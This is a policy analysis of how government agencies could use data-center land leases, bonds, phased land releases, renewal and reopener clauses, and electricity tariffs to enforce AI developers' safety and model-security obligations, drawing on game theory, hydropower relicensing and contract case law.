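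A threat is credible if the side making it would prefer to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how to make threats credible, mostly in the context of nuclear war. Reinhard Selten later made the idea precise by ruling out strategies that rely on threats a player would not carry out when the time came. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) reviews several of Schelling's methods, some of which apply to leases.

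One way for an agency to make its threat more credible is to make it smaller. A developer is more likely to believe a threat that the agency could carry out with little harm to itself, and the agency can raise the pressure in steps if the developer holds out. For example, it could begin with a modest charge and increase it every month that the developer keeps inspectors out. Graduated sanctions also provide what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. If a late report and a refusal to secure model weights both led to eviction, a developer that had already missed a deadline would have no further reason to protect the weights.

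Schelling also saw that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, like a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. An agency could do this by giving the decision to someone with different priorities. Governments let an independent central bank set interest rates because voters and politicians can be better off with a banker who doesn't share their preferences. Similarly, a safety inspector with the power to declare a developer's bond forfeited would not have to weigh the loss of rent.

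Such commitments work only if they are hard to undo. Executive orders are easy to undo, as when Biden's order was revoked after six months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about his 2023 order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government until the next administration ended it. A ten-year lease will outlast at least one presidency. If *q* is 80% under the administration that signs the lease but 10% under its successor, the expected penalty from the $400 million bond falls from $160 million to $20 million.

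Even a penalty required by statute can lose its force. In 1962, after Brazil nationalized a telephone company, Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and failed to meet its obligations within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990), the United States used the amendment only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had taken over the facilities of several oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized nearly all the rest of the industry because it had already lost its aid. Congress gradually weakened the rule and in effect dropped it in 1973.

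The amendment left the president no choice, which seemed to solve the problem of *q*, but cutting off all the aid at once reduced *L* to zero for every later breach. The same would happen with a bond that the developer forfeits and doesn't have to replace.

A very large sanction also gives the developer a reason to keep *q* low by its own efforts. In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015), the risk that a host government will change the terms gives a foreign company an incentive to influence the country's politics. A developer with $20 billion at stake can afford to lobby heavily to keep the chance of termination at half a percent. If public agencies come to depend on its models, it may not need to lobby. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* divides a customer's ability to recover its losses by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the cost of switching to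 another supplier. The formula is an assumption, but it seems right that higher switching costs would make it harder for a government customer to recover its losses too.

### When reputation is worth the cost

Reputation can make it worthwhile to impose a sanction that hurts whoever imposes it, though it is less dependable than it sounds. Selten imagined a chain store that faces a different rival in each of several towns, one after another. A price war costs the chain money but might deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain accepts the newcomer. The rival in the next-to-last town knows that a price war there would not deter the last rival, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights.

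In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson showed that the result changes if rivals have even a little doubt about whether the chain benefits from fighting. In one of their examples, each rival gains 0.5 if it enters and the chain gives in, and loses 0.5 if the chain fights. The rivals initially see a 10% chance that the chain benefits from fighting. Even an ordinary chain then has reason to fight early on, and no rival enters until the last three towns.

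For an agency with twenty sites to lease, this would mean that the first seventeen tenants comply. With only four sites, the number the Energy Department offered in the autumn of 2025, only the first would. The exact numbers depend on the payoffs, and an agency rarely knows which site will be its last. Still, it has more reason to enforce an early lease than a late one. In the model, it also can't quietly overlook a breach and recover later, because once the chain has given in, every later rival treats it as weak. Deterrence works only if later applicants know what happened, so an agency that settles disputes in secret gains little from being tough.

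### Delaying the benefit

Courts can enforce a lease, though not always quickly or well. Economists have studied the harder case of agreements that no court can enforce. An agreement is self-enforcing if, at every stage, each side would lose more in future benefits by breaking it than it would gain now.

Thomas and Worrall (1994) model a company that invests in a foreign country year after year. Each year the government can seize everything the investment has produced. If it does, the company never invests there again. The government therefore keeps the agreement only if the payment it receives this year, plus the value of what it expects to receive later, is at least as large as what it could seize now.

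If both sides knew which year would be the last, the government would seize the output in that year, so the company would not invest. With no fixed end, an agreement is possible. Under the best agreement for the company, investment starts below the efficient level and then rises in steps, never falling. The government receives nothing at first and is paid later. A government that cares only about the total it receives doesn't mind waiting, and the money still to come gives it a growing reason not to seize the output. Thomas and Worrall call the delayed payment a "carrot".

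In the obsolescing bargain model, the government can break its word while the company keeps delivering benefits. With a safety obligation, the developer is the one that can break its word, and the agency provides the benefits, such as land, power and chip licenses. The agency should therefore deliver these benefits late, after the developer has met its obligations.

An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. A state offers a developer $1.5 billion over ten years for meeting a safety obligation that costs $100 million a year. As with the bond, a breach has a 40% chance of being caught and punished. A developer that is punished loses that year's payment and all later ones, but is also freed from the obligation. For simplicity, a dollar in ten years counts as much as a dollar now.

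| Payment schedule | Years in which the developer complies |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion at signing | None |
| $150 million at the end of each year | Years 1 to 8 |
| $100 million at the end of each year, and another $500 million at the end of year 10 | All ten |

With equal payments, the developer has only $150 million at stake in year ten, the last year. The expected penalty is $60 million, so it breaks its promise. In year nine it could lose that year's $150 million and the $90 million it expects to keep in year ten. The expected penalty is then $96 million, still slightly too little to make it comply. In year eight the expected penalty reaches about $118 million, and the developer complies. Under the last schedule, the yearly payments only cover the cost of compliance. The developer has $600 million to lose in every year, so the expected penalty stays at $240 million.

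Ray (2002) proved in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* that this pattern is very general. Whenever one side can commit to the current terms and the other can't, and the temptation to cheat has some effect, every efficient agreement eventually settles into the terms that are best for the side that might cheat. Bargaining power affects how long that takes, and if that side holds all the power, it gets those terms from the beginning. A developer that several states are courting could therefore refuse to wait for better terms, although even then, in Ray's model, it would receive the benefits over time rather than at signing.

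In practice, an agency would also have some legal remedies. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) model a seller who can be sued for breach and can also lose the relationship. A seller with high costs may be tempted to trade large volumes at high prices early and then walk away, which they call a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. Delaying payments and increasing volumes gradually prevents this.

Companies have used the same method against governments. Imperial Oil canceled its Cold Lake project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the National Energy Program began. When it revived the project, it planned to invest in six stages. According to Thomas and Worrall, an executive said the company wanted to make sure the incentives were still there. An agency could similarly release land in blocks, with each new block depending on the developer's record at the last one.

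Delay has drawbacks, however. A self-enforcing agreement works only if both sides are patient, and a developer in a race may value a dollar next year at much less than a dollar today. In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, the efficient level of investment is possible only if both sides value next year's dollar at 67 cents or more. Quicker access to energy is also hard to postpone, because its value depends on coming early.

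The developer also has to trust the agency. An agency that has held back $500 million until year ten has a reason to claim a breach in year nine so that it can keep the money. And cutting off a developer for good hurts both sides, so after a breach they may prefer to make a new deal. In another example from Thomas and Worrall, allowing for this raises the value that each side must put on next year's dollar from 50 cents to about 71.

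### Reputation with customers and the next site

The model of the developer leaves out several reasons to comply that don't depend on the agency's sanction, the simplest of which is bad publicity. If every detected breach became public and cost the developer $200 million in lost business, the expected loss would be $100 million, enough to make the developer comply even on land the agency had sold outright.

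Customers may also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. Audits and fines increase it further, but the analysis assumes perfect enforcement, equivalent to setting *p* and *q* to 1. Customers have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. For example, a company that uses a model to answer support calls may not care much about keeping a copy from a foreign intelligence service.

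Repeated dealings can restore leverage that the agency gave away. Suppose the developer expects to earn $1 billion from another public site, and a detected breach would give the agency an even chance of refusing it. If the probability of detection, *p*, is also 0.5, the expected penalty is $250 million. Refusing a new site is also easier than closing an old one, because nothing has been built there yet. But the agency loses this leverage when the developer has all the land it needs, and has little of it if a neighboring state would provide the next site. For the threat of refusal to work well, agencies would have to share their records of breaches.

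### Developers that value safety

Some developers would take many of the precautions anyway. If a developer would willingly spend $60 million of the $100 million, the obligation costs it only $40 million extra, and even the doubtful threat to terminate the lease is enough to keep it complying. Developers may lose this willingness as they race each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that they also have reason to underinvest in safety research because others share the benefits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that even a company that sincerely wants to keep high standards can't credibly promise to without outside enforcement. Such a company might welcome a bond because posting one would make its promise believable to rivals.

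A formal model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports this up to a point. In the model, one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety requirements leave both companies better off and the technology safer. But a weak requirement on the second company alone can lead the first to cut its spending, so that the final product just meets the minimum and is less safe than it would be with no rule. A lease that put a light security duty on the site owner might have a similar effect if the developer responded by doing less.

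### Compliance costs that rise

The example also assumed that compliance costs the same every year, but security obligations are likely to become more expensive as models become more valuable to steal. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a level of protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. They intend the standard to be updated, so a developer that agreed to follow it would not know how much compliance would cost in the future.

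If compliance cost $100 million at first and rose by 10% a year, it would pass the bond's $160 million expected penalty after five years, or after three at 20%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If compliance costs grew that fast, the bond would be too small within a year. They need not, since guards and locked rooms don't become more expensive when a model gets larger.

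If an agency used a reopener clause to move a developer from ordinary security to something like SL5, it would raise *c*, and the developer might find it cheaper to stop complying, even after years of compliance. The agency would therefore need the right to increase the bond at the same time.

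## Lease length, renewal and termination on federal land

A lease gives the government continuing leverage only if the government could realistically take the land back, by ending the lease early or declining to renew it. That depends partly on the lease's terms and partly on what a court would make the government pay for breaking them.

### Military leases

By default, Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code limits leases of military land to five years and requires that the Secretary of the military department be able to revoke them at any time. The Secretary can depart from either rule after finding that this will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Each departure requires a separate finding, so the Army could sign a 50-year lease and keep the power to revoke it at any time.

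The Army has used the exception on length. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the data centers at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground will have 50-year leases. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) adds that such leases give the Army a right to inspect the site and require the tenant to restore the land when the lease ends. The Department of the Air Force offers "a long-term lease" in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* but does not give a number of years.

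None of these descriptions mentions the revocation clause, and the Army was still negotiating its terms when it announced the two winners in March 2026. The clause probably won't survive in its statutory form, since few investors would spend billions of dollars on a building if the landlord could evict them at will. The Army also gave up some bargaining power by choosing one company for each site and entering exclusive negotiations before the lease terms were settled. It wants the Fort Bliss site to start operating in fiscal year 2027, which leaves little time to hold out for difficult conditions.

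For safety purposes, a narrower revocation clause might work better than the one in the statute. A power to revoke for any reason creates a risk of hold-up, but if the Army could revoke only for a serious and proven breach of a safety obligation, the tenant could avoid eviction by complying.

### Why lenders want a long lease

A company that builds on federal land can offer a bank the building and the remaining years of the lease as security for a loan, but not the land. If the lease ends before the loan is repaid, the company usually loses the building too, and the bank is left with a claim against a company that has lost its main asset. Lenders therefore want the lease to outlast the loan by some years.

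A shorter loan means much higher yearly payments. If a site owner borrows $2 billion at 7% and repays it in equal installments, the payments are about $189 million a year over 20 years, but about $488 million a year over five. A five-year lease would therefore rule out many projects that could easily cover their costs over 20 years.

A long lease doesn't solve this problem if the government can revoke it at will. If the lender estimates a 2% chance of revocation each year, it has about a one-in-three chance of losing its security within 20 years. It will charge for that risk or refuse to lend, so revocation at will is probably incompatible with private finance. The risk is more tolerable, and private finance is still possible, if only a breach by the borrower can end the lease, because the lender can check the borrower's record and require compliance as a condition of the loan.

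### Energy Department leases

The Energy Department's offer at Idaho National Laboratory divides a lease into 6 to 18 months of development, one to two years of construction and at least ten years of operation, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). The department would then consider renewal after a formal review. The proposed term at Oak Ridge is 20 to 30 years with options to renew, according to Sweetspot, a service that summarizes government tenders.

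A formal review could be a good time to examine a developer's safety record, but it comes late. If renewal will be worth $1 billion to a company in ten years, it is worth about $386 million when the company signs the lease, at a discount rate of 10% a year. The threat of losing the renewal grows as the date approaches, then disappears once the department renews the lease, unless another renewal lies ahead.

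The Oak Ridge terms would make refusal costly for the tenant. When the lease ends, the Department of Energy can require the tenant to demolish the buildings and restore the land at its own expense, or it can keep the buildings without paying for them. Keeping the buildings also makes the department's threat more credible, because it could rent them to another company instead of being left with empty land, although the old tenant would presumably take the chips.

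On the 95 acres beside the laboratory, the solicitation requires the tenant to finish this work at least 24 months before the lease ends, unless the parties agree otherwise. The department would have to decide on renewal well before then. A developer refused renewal could keep using the site until the demolition began, but would no longer have a renewal to lose. The department would need some other sanction for that period, such as a fine.

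At some former nuclear sites, the department leases land under a different law, the Hall Amendment. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* caps these leases at a shorter term of ten years, but a lease can include an option to renew for longer if the Secretary of Energy finds that this will promote national security or be in the public interest.

If the tenant can exercise the renewal option simply by asking, the government has in effect granted the longer lease on the first day. The option could instead lapse if the tenant, or the developer renting from it, has an unresolved breach of a safety obligation. The department would then have leverage in year ten without having to bargain for it again.

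The ten-year cap matters at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. *CX-270875* (2025), an environmental notice from the U.S. Department of Energy, proposed leasing 189 acres there under the Hall Amendment. By April 2026, Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased about that much for AI and cloud data centers, according to the department's *CX-270956* (2026). These acres are "Batch 1" of a phased lease. Neither notice gives the lease's length or any renewal terms.

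### Releasing land in phases

Releasing land in blocks gives an agency leverage only while the company still wants more. In a hypothetical case, an agency has six plots and releases one a year to a company that both owns the site and trains the models. Each plot is worth $150 million to the company. As with the performance bond, complying costs $100 million a year and a breach has a 40% chance of being caught and punished. The punishment here is the loss of all remaining plots.

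Each unreleased plot then adds $60 million to the expected penalty. The company complies when two plots are left and the penalty is $120 million, but stops complying when one is left and the penalty falls to $60 million. The agency has leverage for most of construction but none during the decade or more of operation that follows.

The agency could make its leverage last longer by leasing the best plot last. If that plot were worth $300 million because it lay next to a substation, the threat to withhold it would be enough on its own to secure compliance for as long as the company still wanted it. The drawback is that, until the plot is leased, the agency collects no rent on it and the company builds less.

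The size of the phases matters too. Energy Department slides published by the National Academies describe up to 700 acres and three phases of development at Paducah, a former enrichment plant in Kentucky. The U.S. Department of Energy has since announced plans to lease about 785 acres as Parcel B (*CX-270971*, 2026) and about 188 acres as Parcel C (*CX-270955*, 2026). Parcel B makes up four-fifths of the combined area, so a tenant that already held it might not concede much to get Parcel C.

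Portsmouth looks better suited to phasing, because construction there will take years. In November, Pike County (2026) published for comment a draft term sheet for a campus of up to seventeen data center buildings on several thousand acres. Batch 1 is well under a tenth of that area. But the campus includes both private and federal land. If the department held back the next batch, the company might be able to put the next building on private land, so the department's leverage would depend on how much of the campus needs federal land.

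### From the Energy Department to OpenAI

At Portsmouth, one company leases the land and another will use the computers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026) describes the tenant as an affiliate of SB Energy, an energy and data center company backed by the Japanese group SoftBank. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that SB Energy would build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first capacity is due in 2028.

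Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips there, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the buildings' value.

If the ground lease for the federal land follows the ten-year limit, it will come up for renewal while OpenAI is still leasing the building. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* reports that OpenAI's lease is ten years, but the companies' announcement says 20.

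The Energy Department's fact sheet lists what SB Energy has promised for the project, including new power plants, transmission lines and faster cleanup of the site, but nothing on model evaluations or the protection of weights. If the ground lease did require either, OpenAI would have to comply only if its own lease with SB Energy repeated the requirement. The leases under Biden's order have the same gap.

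Government contracts often extend their terms to other companies through a "flow-down" clause, which requires a contractor to put the same terms into its own contracts. Under the Oak Ridge solicitation, the tenant may have to include anti-kickback rules in all its subcontracts, defined as agreements to obtain supplies, materials, equipment or services. A developer renting space is the tenant's customer rather than its supplier, so a flow-down clause for safety would have to cover subleases explicitly. It should probably cover service agreements as well, or a developer could avoid it by buying computing capacity without renting any part of the building.

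Even a perfect flow-down clause would leave SB Energy to enforce the duty against its only customer, because the Energy Department couldn't normally sue OpenAI over a promise made only to SB Energy. The rental agreement could give the department a right to enforce the promise directly, or OpenAI could sign a separate agreement with the department.

At Oak Ridge, the department could get that signature by approving a sublease only after the developer had accepted the safety obligations in its own name. A tenant there needs the department's written approval for any sublease, and the department may refuse "for any justifiable reason". This power is most useful before the developer moves in. If the site owner has already built the halls for one customer, refusing that customer could leave the halls empty.

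The department can also exclude a company from the project if its foreign-influence reviews find a risk, and nobody can appeal the result. A similar power over safety would let the government remove a developer without closing the building. That would hurt the site owner less than termination, especially if another developer was waiting for space, so the threat of removal would be easier to believe.

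The user of the building may also change for ordinary commercial reasons. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to rent the site to someone else at the same price. If it can't, it must try to sell, and Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall (Dina 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). A safety obligation that named OpenAI alone would end with OpenAI's tenancy, so the lease has to bind whoever comes next.

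Pike County's draft shows how a local government might write this. It defines "the Company" as SB Energy and its affiliates, together with project owners, tenants, operators, successors and assigns. This broad definition is sensible, but it can't bind a tenant that hasn't signed the agreement or accepted its terms elsewhere. The draft mostly covers financial terms, such as payments in exchange for a 15-year property tax exemption.

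If OpenAI's lease made a serious safety breach a default, and OpenAI lost the building as a result, Nvidia could face a claim under its guarantee. Nvidia would therefore have a reason to ask whether OpenAI was complying, even though OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out. For the same reason, Nvidia and SB Energy would probably resist such a term.

### Notice, cure and the lender's rights

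Before ending a commercial ground lease over a breach, a landlord must usually send the tenant a notice describing the problem and allow a set time to fix it, known as the cure period. The tenant's lender usually gets its own notice and extra time to act if the tenant doesn't.

Suppose the site owner has 60 days to cure a breach and its lender has another 90. If the developer turns inspectors away on January 1, the agency can't end the lease until the end of May. That delay may be acceptable for a late report, but it is long if the inspectors suspect that someone is copying a model. The agency would want a separate right to order immediate precautions during the cure periods.

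Some breaches can't be reversed. A developer can admit inspectors a month late, but it can't recover weights that a foreign intelligence service has copied. A lease therefore has to define what counts as a cure in such cases. It might require the developer to close the security gap, pay a fixed sum and accept closer inspection.

The lender's rights can also make safety conditions harder to enforce. If a tenant misses its rent, the lender can pay it, but the lender can't run a safety evaluation on someone else's model. Lenders therefore usually ask the landlord to excuse any breach they can't cure if they take over the lease. Under a standard clause of this kind, a bank could replace the site owner as tenant and have the safety breach excused, while the developer that committed it stayed in the building.

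Developers that rent often ask for protection too. In a non-disturbance agreement, the landowner promises to let a subtenant stay even if the ground lease ends. This is reasonable when the site owner has failed to pay its rent and the developer has done nothing wrong. But if the promise were unconditional, terminating the ground lease would no longer threaten the developer. The agency should therefore protect the developer only while the developer meets its safety obligations. The agreement would also give the agency a direct contract with the developer, which the chain of leases lacks.

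A lease should grant the right to enter a building separately from the rights to read its security logs and test a model, because a right of entry isn't a right to do either. The Texas Tech University System's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025), which leases public university land to a company called Fermi SPE, has one clause on the landlord's right of entry and another on "quiet enjoyment", a tenant's right to use the land without interference. Under the Oak Ridge solicitation, officials may enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency.

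### Hydropower relicensing

Since 1920, most private companies, cities and other non-federal owners have needed a federal license to generate hydropower, and the law has stayed much the same. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now issues these licenses. A dam can't move, its owner invests heavily in it, and its license eventually expires, so the licensing record shows how a government tends to act when it can refuse to renew.

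A first license can last up to 50 years and a renewed one 30 to 50. In 2017 the Commission made 40 years the usual license length at non-federal dams. An owner must say whether it wants a new license at least five years before the old one expires and apply at least two years before.

The Commission hardly ever refuses to renew a license. The standard exception is Edwards Dam on the Kennebec River in Maine. In 1997 the Commission denied its owner a new license and ordered the dam's removal, the first time it had done so against an owner's wishes. Edwards was old and blocked migrating fish from a long stretch of river. Its capacity was only about 3.5 megawatts, so the government had little electricity to lose. A later settlement between the parties funded the removal, and the dam came down in 1999. The law also allows the government to take over a dam when its license expires, but it would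 have to pay the owner's net investment, and it appears never to have done so.

This weakens an agency's threat not to renew a lease. A large AI data center would be more like a major dam than like the Edwards Dam. Officials would be reluctant to lose it, and a developer that knew the record of past renewals would expect its own lease to be renewed.

Renewal still changes a lot because the government can attach new conditions. Many dams got their first licenses before the main environmental laws existed. In 1986 Congress told the Commission to give fish, wildlife and recreation equal consideration with power. A new license may require the owner to release more water into the river or build a fish passage. Federal fisheries agencies can require fish passages and states can set water quality terms, and the Commission generally has to include these conditions in the license.

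Such conditions can decide a dam's future. When PacifiCorp's license for its dams on the Klamath River expired in 2006, a new license would have required the company to build fish passages at four of them. It eventually concluded that removing the four dams under a settlement would be cheaper for its customers than relicensing, and demolition finished in 2024 without anyone having to refuse a license. This suggests that a body that gains nothing from the rent, such as a testing institute, should set the safety conditions, and that the landlord should be required to adopt them.

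If the Commission hasn't decided on a new license by the time the old one expires, it issues annual licenses on the old terms. The Klamath dams ran on these for years. An owner that expects stricter conditions therefore benefits from a slow review. An AI lease could avoid this by automatically applying the current safety standard to any tenant that stays past its term.

Forty years is far too long to wait for a new security standard, and even ten may be too long. The Commission's reopener clauses are a partial solution. By law, the Commission can't normally change a license during its term without the owner's consent, so its standard license terms reserve the power to order reasonable changes to protect fish and wildlife, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The owner agrees to this by accepting the license.

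A regulator with the power to change a license may choose not to use it. In *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. FERC* (2006), a fishing group wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consult federal fisheries officials about a California hydropower project, because the government had listed the local salmon as threatened after licensing the project. A federal appeals court held that the license's reopener clauses gave the Commission discretion to act but did not oblige it to begin the consultation.

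A reopener clause in an AI lease would therefore work better if its trigger didn't depend on the landlord's willingness to act. For example, the parties could agree to review the security terms every two years and whenever a named standards body published a new edition of its standard. The clause would also need limits, or lenders would treat it as an open-ended cost. It could cover only model security and evaluator access, and cap the extra cost at a fixed amount a year unless both sides agreed to more. However, the cap could block the most important upgrade, which may also be the most expensive.

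Revoking a license can also end the Commission's authority over a dam. For more than a decade, the Commission told the owner of Edenville Dam in Michigan to increase the amount of floodwater the dam could safely release. The owner did not do so, and in 2018 the Commission revoked its license to generate power. Responsibility for the dam then passed from federal regulators to the state. In May 2020 the dam failed after heavy rain, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes.

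Evicting a developer could have a similar result. The developer would lose the building but keep its models, and it could run them on private land, outside the lease's terms. Termination protects the public only if the danger lies in the site, as it might if the building were too insecure to hold valuable model weights. If a developer refuses to have its models evaluated, a sanction that keeps it bound by the lease is more useful.

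### What it costs to change or end a lease

If a lease allows the government to end it after a breach, the government owes the tenant nothing for doing so properly. It must pay compensation if it changes terms it promised to keep. Two Supreme Court cases illustrate this.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill toward the capital the law required them to hold. In 1989 Congress largely ended this treatment, and many of the institutions suddenly fell short. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government had taken on the risk of such a change and had to pay for the losses.

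A fixed safety term in an AI lease can become expensive to improve. If a lease promised that the 2026 security standard would apply for 20 years, and the government then imposed a stricter one on its tenants, the tenants could claim the extra cost. But a law that applied to every AI developer in the country usually wouldn't break the lease, even if it affected the tenants, unless the government had promised to bear that risk.

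In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the government's liability depended on the wording of its leases. In 1981 two oil companies paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina, which gave them a chance to seek permission to explore and drill. In 1990 Congress passed a law that delayed the approval of their plans. The leases were subject to existing laws and to certain kinds of future regulations, but not to the new law. The Court decided that the government had repudiated the contracts and had to return the $156 million, even though the companies might never have received permission to drill.

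An agency that wants to tighten safety terms later should include a reopener clause in the lease, naming the kinds of rules that may change. If it uses the clause as written, it is carrying out the contract. Without one, even a well-founded new requirement could lead to a claim for damages.

Giving a data center tenant a refund like Mobil's might cost the government little, because the tenant pays much of its rent over the course of the lease. Compensation for lost profits would cost far more. If the government wrongly ended the lease on opening day for the $2 billion building in the hold-up example, the owner could claim about $2.3 billion. The money might not come from the agency's own budget, since a permanent federal fund pays many judgments against the United States, but officials would have to defend the payment in public.

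The government's dealings with offshore wind companies show how ending a lease before construction differs from interfering with it later. In March 2026 the French company TotalEnergies agreed to give up two leases and invest in American oil and gas, and the Interior Department agreed to pay it nearly $1 billion, roughly what it had paid for the leases. TotalEnergies had not built any turbines there, so it had little else to recover.

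Projects under construction were much harder to stop. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended the leases of five wind farms off the East Coast, citing national security. The companies, which had already spent billions of dollars, sued. By early February 2026, federal judges had allowed work to resume at all five while the cases continued.

These disputes were about a change of policy, and no tenant had broken a safety condition. An agency with inspection reports and a termination clause would have a stronger case. But a judge deciding whether to halt an eviction would also weigh the tenant's losses, which are largest after construction. An agency that wants to act quickly would do better with a sanction that would do little harm if a court later reversed it, such as a temporary limit on which models the developer may store at the site.

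## Electricity supply as a continuing condition

Reducing a data center's power is easier to reverse than ending its lease. If a court later rules against the grantor, the utility can restore the supply within hours, and the developer still has its building and chips. The supply also remains valuable to the developer after construction, because the site needs electricity for every hour it operates.

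Electricity therefore looks like the strongest continuing leverage a government could have, provided someone may withhold, reduce or reprice it when a developer breaks a safety obligation. American utility law seldom allows this.

### What continues after the grid connection

A company needs to ask for a grid connection only once. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra demand, strengthens them if necessary and builds a substation.

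Data center operators keep buying electricity under a supply contract and a tariff, which is a published set of prices and terms that a regulator approves for a class of customers. The utility or regional grid operator may also have a right of curtailment, which lets it reduce a customer's supply in certain conditions. Many sites will also want more capacity later. Utilities in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that many data centers draw far less power when they open than after they expand (FERC, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026).

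A state utility commission can usually change a tariff after a hearing, without the customer's consent and without paying damages. This gives a tariff an advantage over a lease, because it works like a reopener clause without having to be negotiated.

### The AEP Ohio tariff

In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved special terms for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts that buy service from AEP Ohio, the utility involved in the Portsmouth project. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they signed up for, even if they use less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up period. Customers must show they can afford this, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel the project or can't meet their obligations.

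Suppose a 500-megawatt data center pays $8 a month for each kilowatt of grid capacity (an invented price). After the build-up period, it owes at least $3.4 million a month, even if every computer is switched off.

These terms address a hold-up problem in which the utility is exposed. It sinks money into lines and substations for one customer, and if that customer leaves or never arrives, households and other businesses may have to pay for them. The terms also discourage companies from reserving capacity they may never use. Requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half after the commission approved the terms.

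These electricity supply terms do not cover what the computers do. A developer that turns away safety inspectors remains a customer in good standing if it pays its electricity bill. The minimum payment also makes pausing a training run for safety reasons slightly more expensive.

Headlines in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* indicate that other states are adopting similar tariffs. The federal government has also promoted the idea that data centers should pay their own way, through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to protect other customers from the cost of new energy infrastructure. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) calls the pledge nonbinding and reports that the White House extended it to several utilities and most Republican governors in July 2026. A state commission can turn the promise to pay into an enforceable tariff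 because it already has authority over costs, but a voluntary pledge to protect model weights could not be enforced through electricity bills in this way.

### Curtailment in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, goes further than the Ohio tariff because it covers physical control of the supply. It applies to customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when a power shortage forces rolling blackouts. In an energy emergency, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, can also require large customers to run their backup generators or reduce their use.

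ERCOT and Texas's utility commission are developing a program to encourage data centers to use less power before an expected emergency, according to Weber (2026) in *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*. They have also asked lawmakers for wider powers over these sites. In July 2026 the commission allowed a data center to share a site with a wind farm, on the condition that it rapidly cuts its power use in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026) suggests in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become a template.

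A shortage of electricity triggers each of these powers, so ERCOT couldn't use them against a developer that left its model weights unguarded when the grid had enough power. They also wouldn't apply to the Army's site at Fort Bliss, because El Paso is on a different grid.

Texas has come closer to setting a non-electrical condition for connecting to the grid. In the summer of 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect, and warned that projects could be denied grid access if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). A state that can ask about ownership and water could presumably ask for a security plan too. But the threat works only on companies that are still waiting, and even they have some bargaining power. In September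 the Public Utility Commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

### Federal rules on large loads

In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large new customers or propose better ones. It suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* lists what the agency wants, including minimum payments backed by credit, live data on power use, and customer-funded equipment for disconnecting a site remotely.

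A developer that has promised to report large training runs would find it harder to hide one if an inspector could see the site's hourly power use, though the same chips also draw power when they answer customers' questions.

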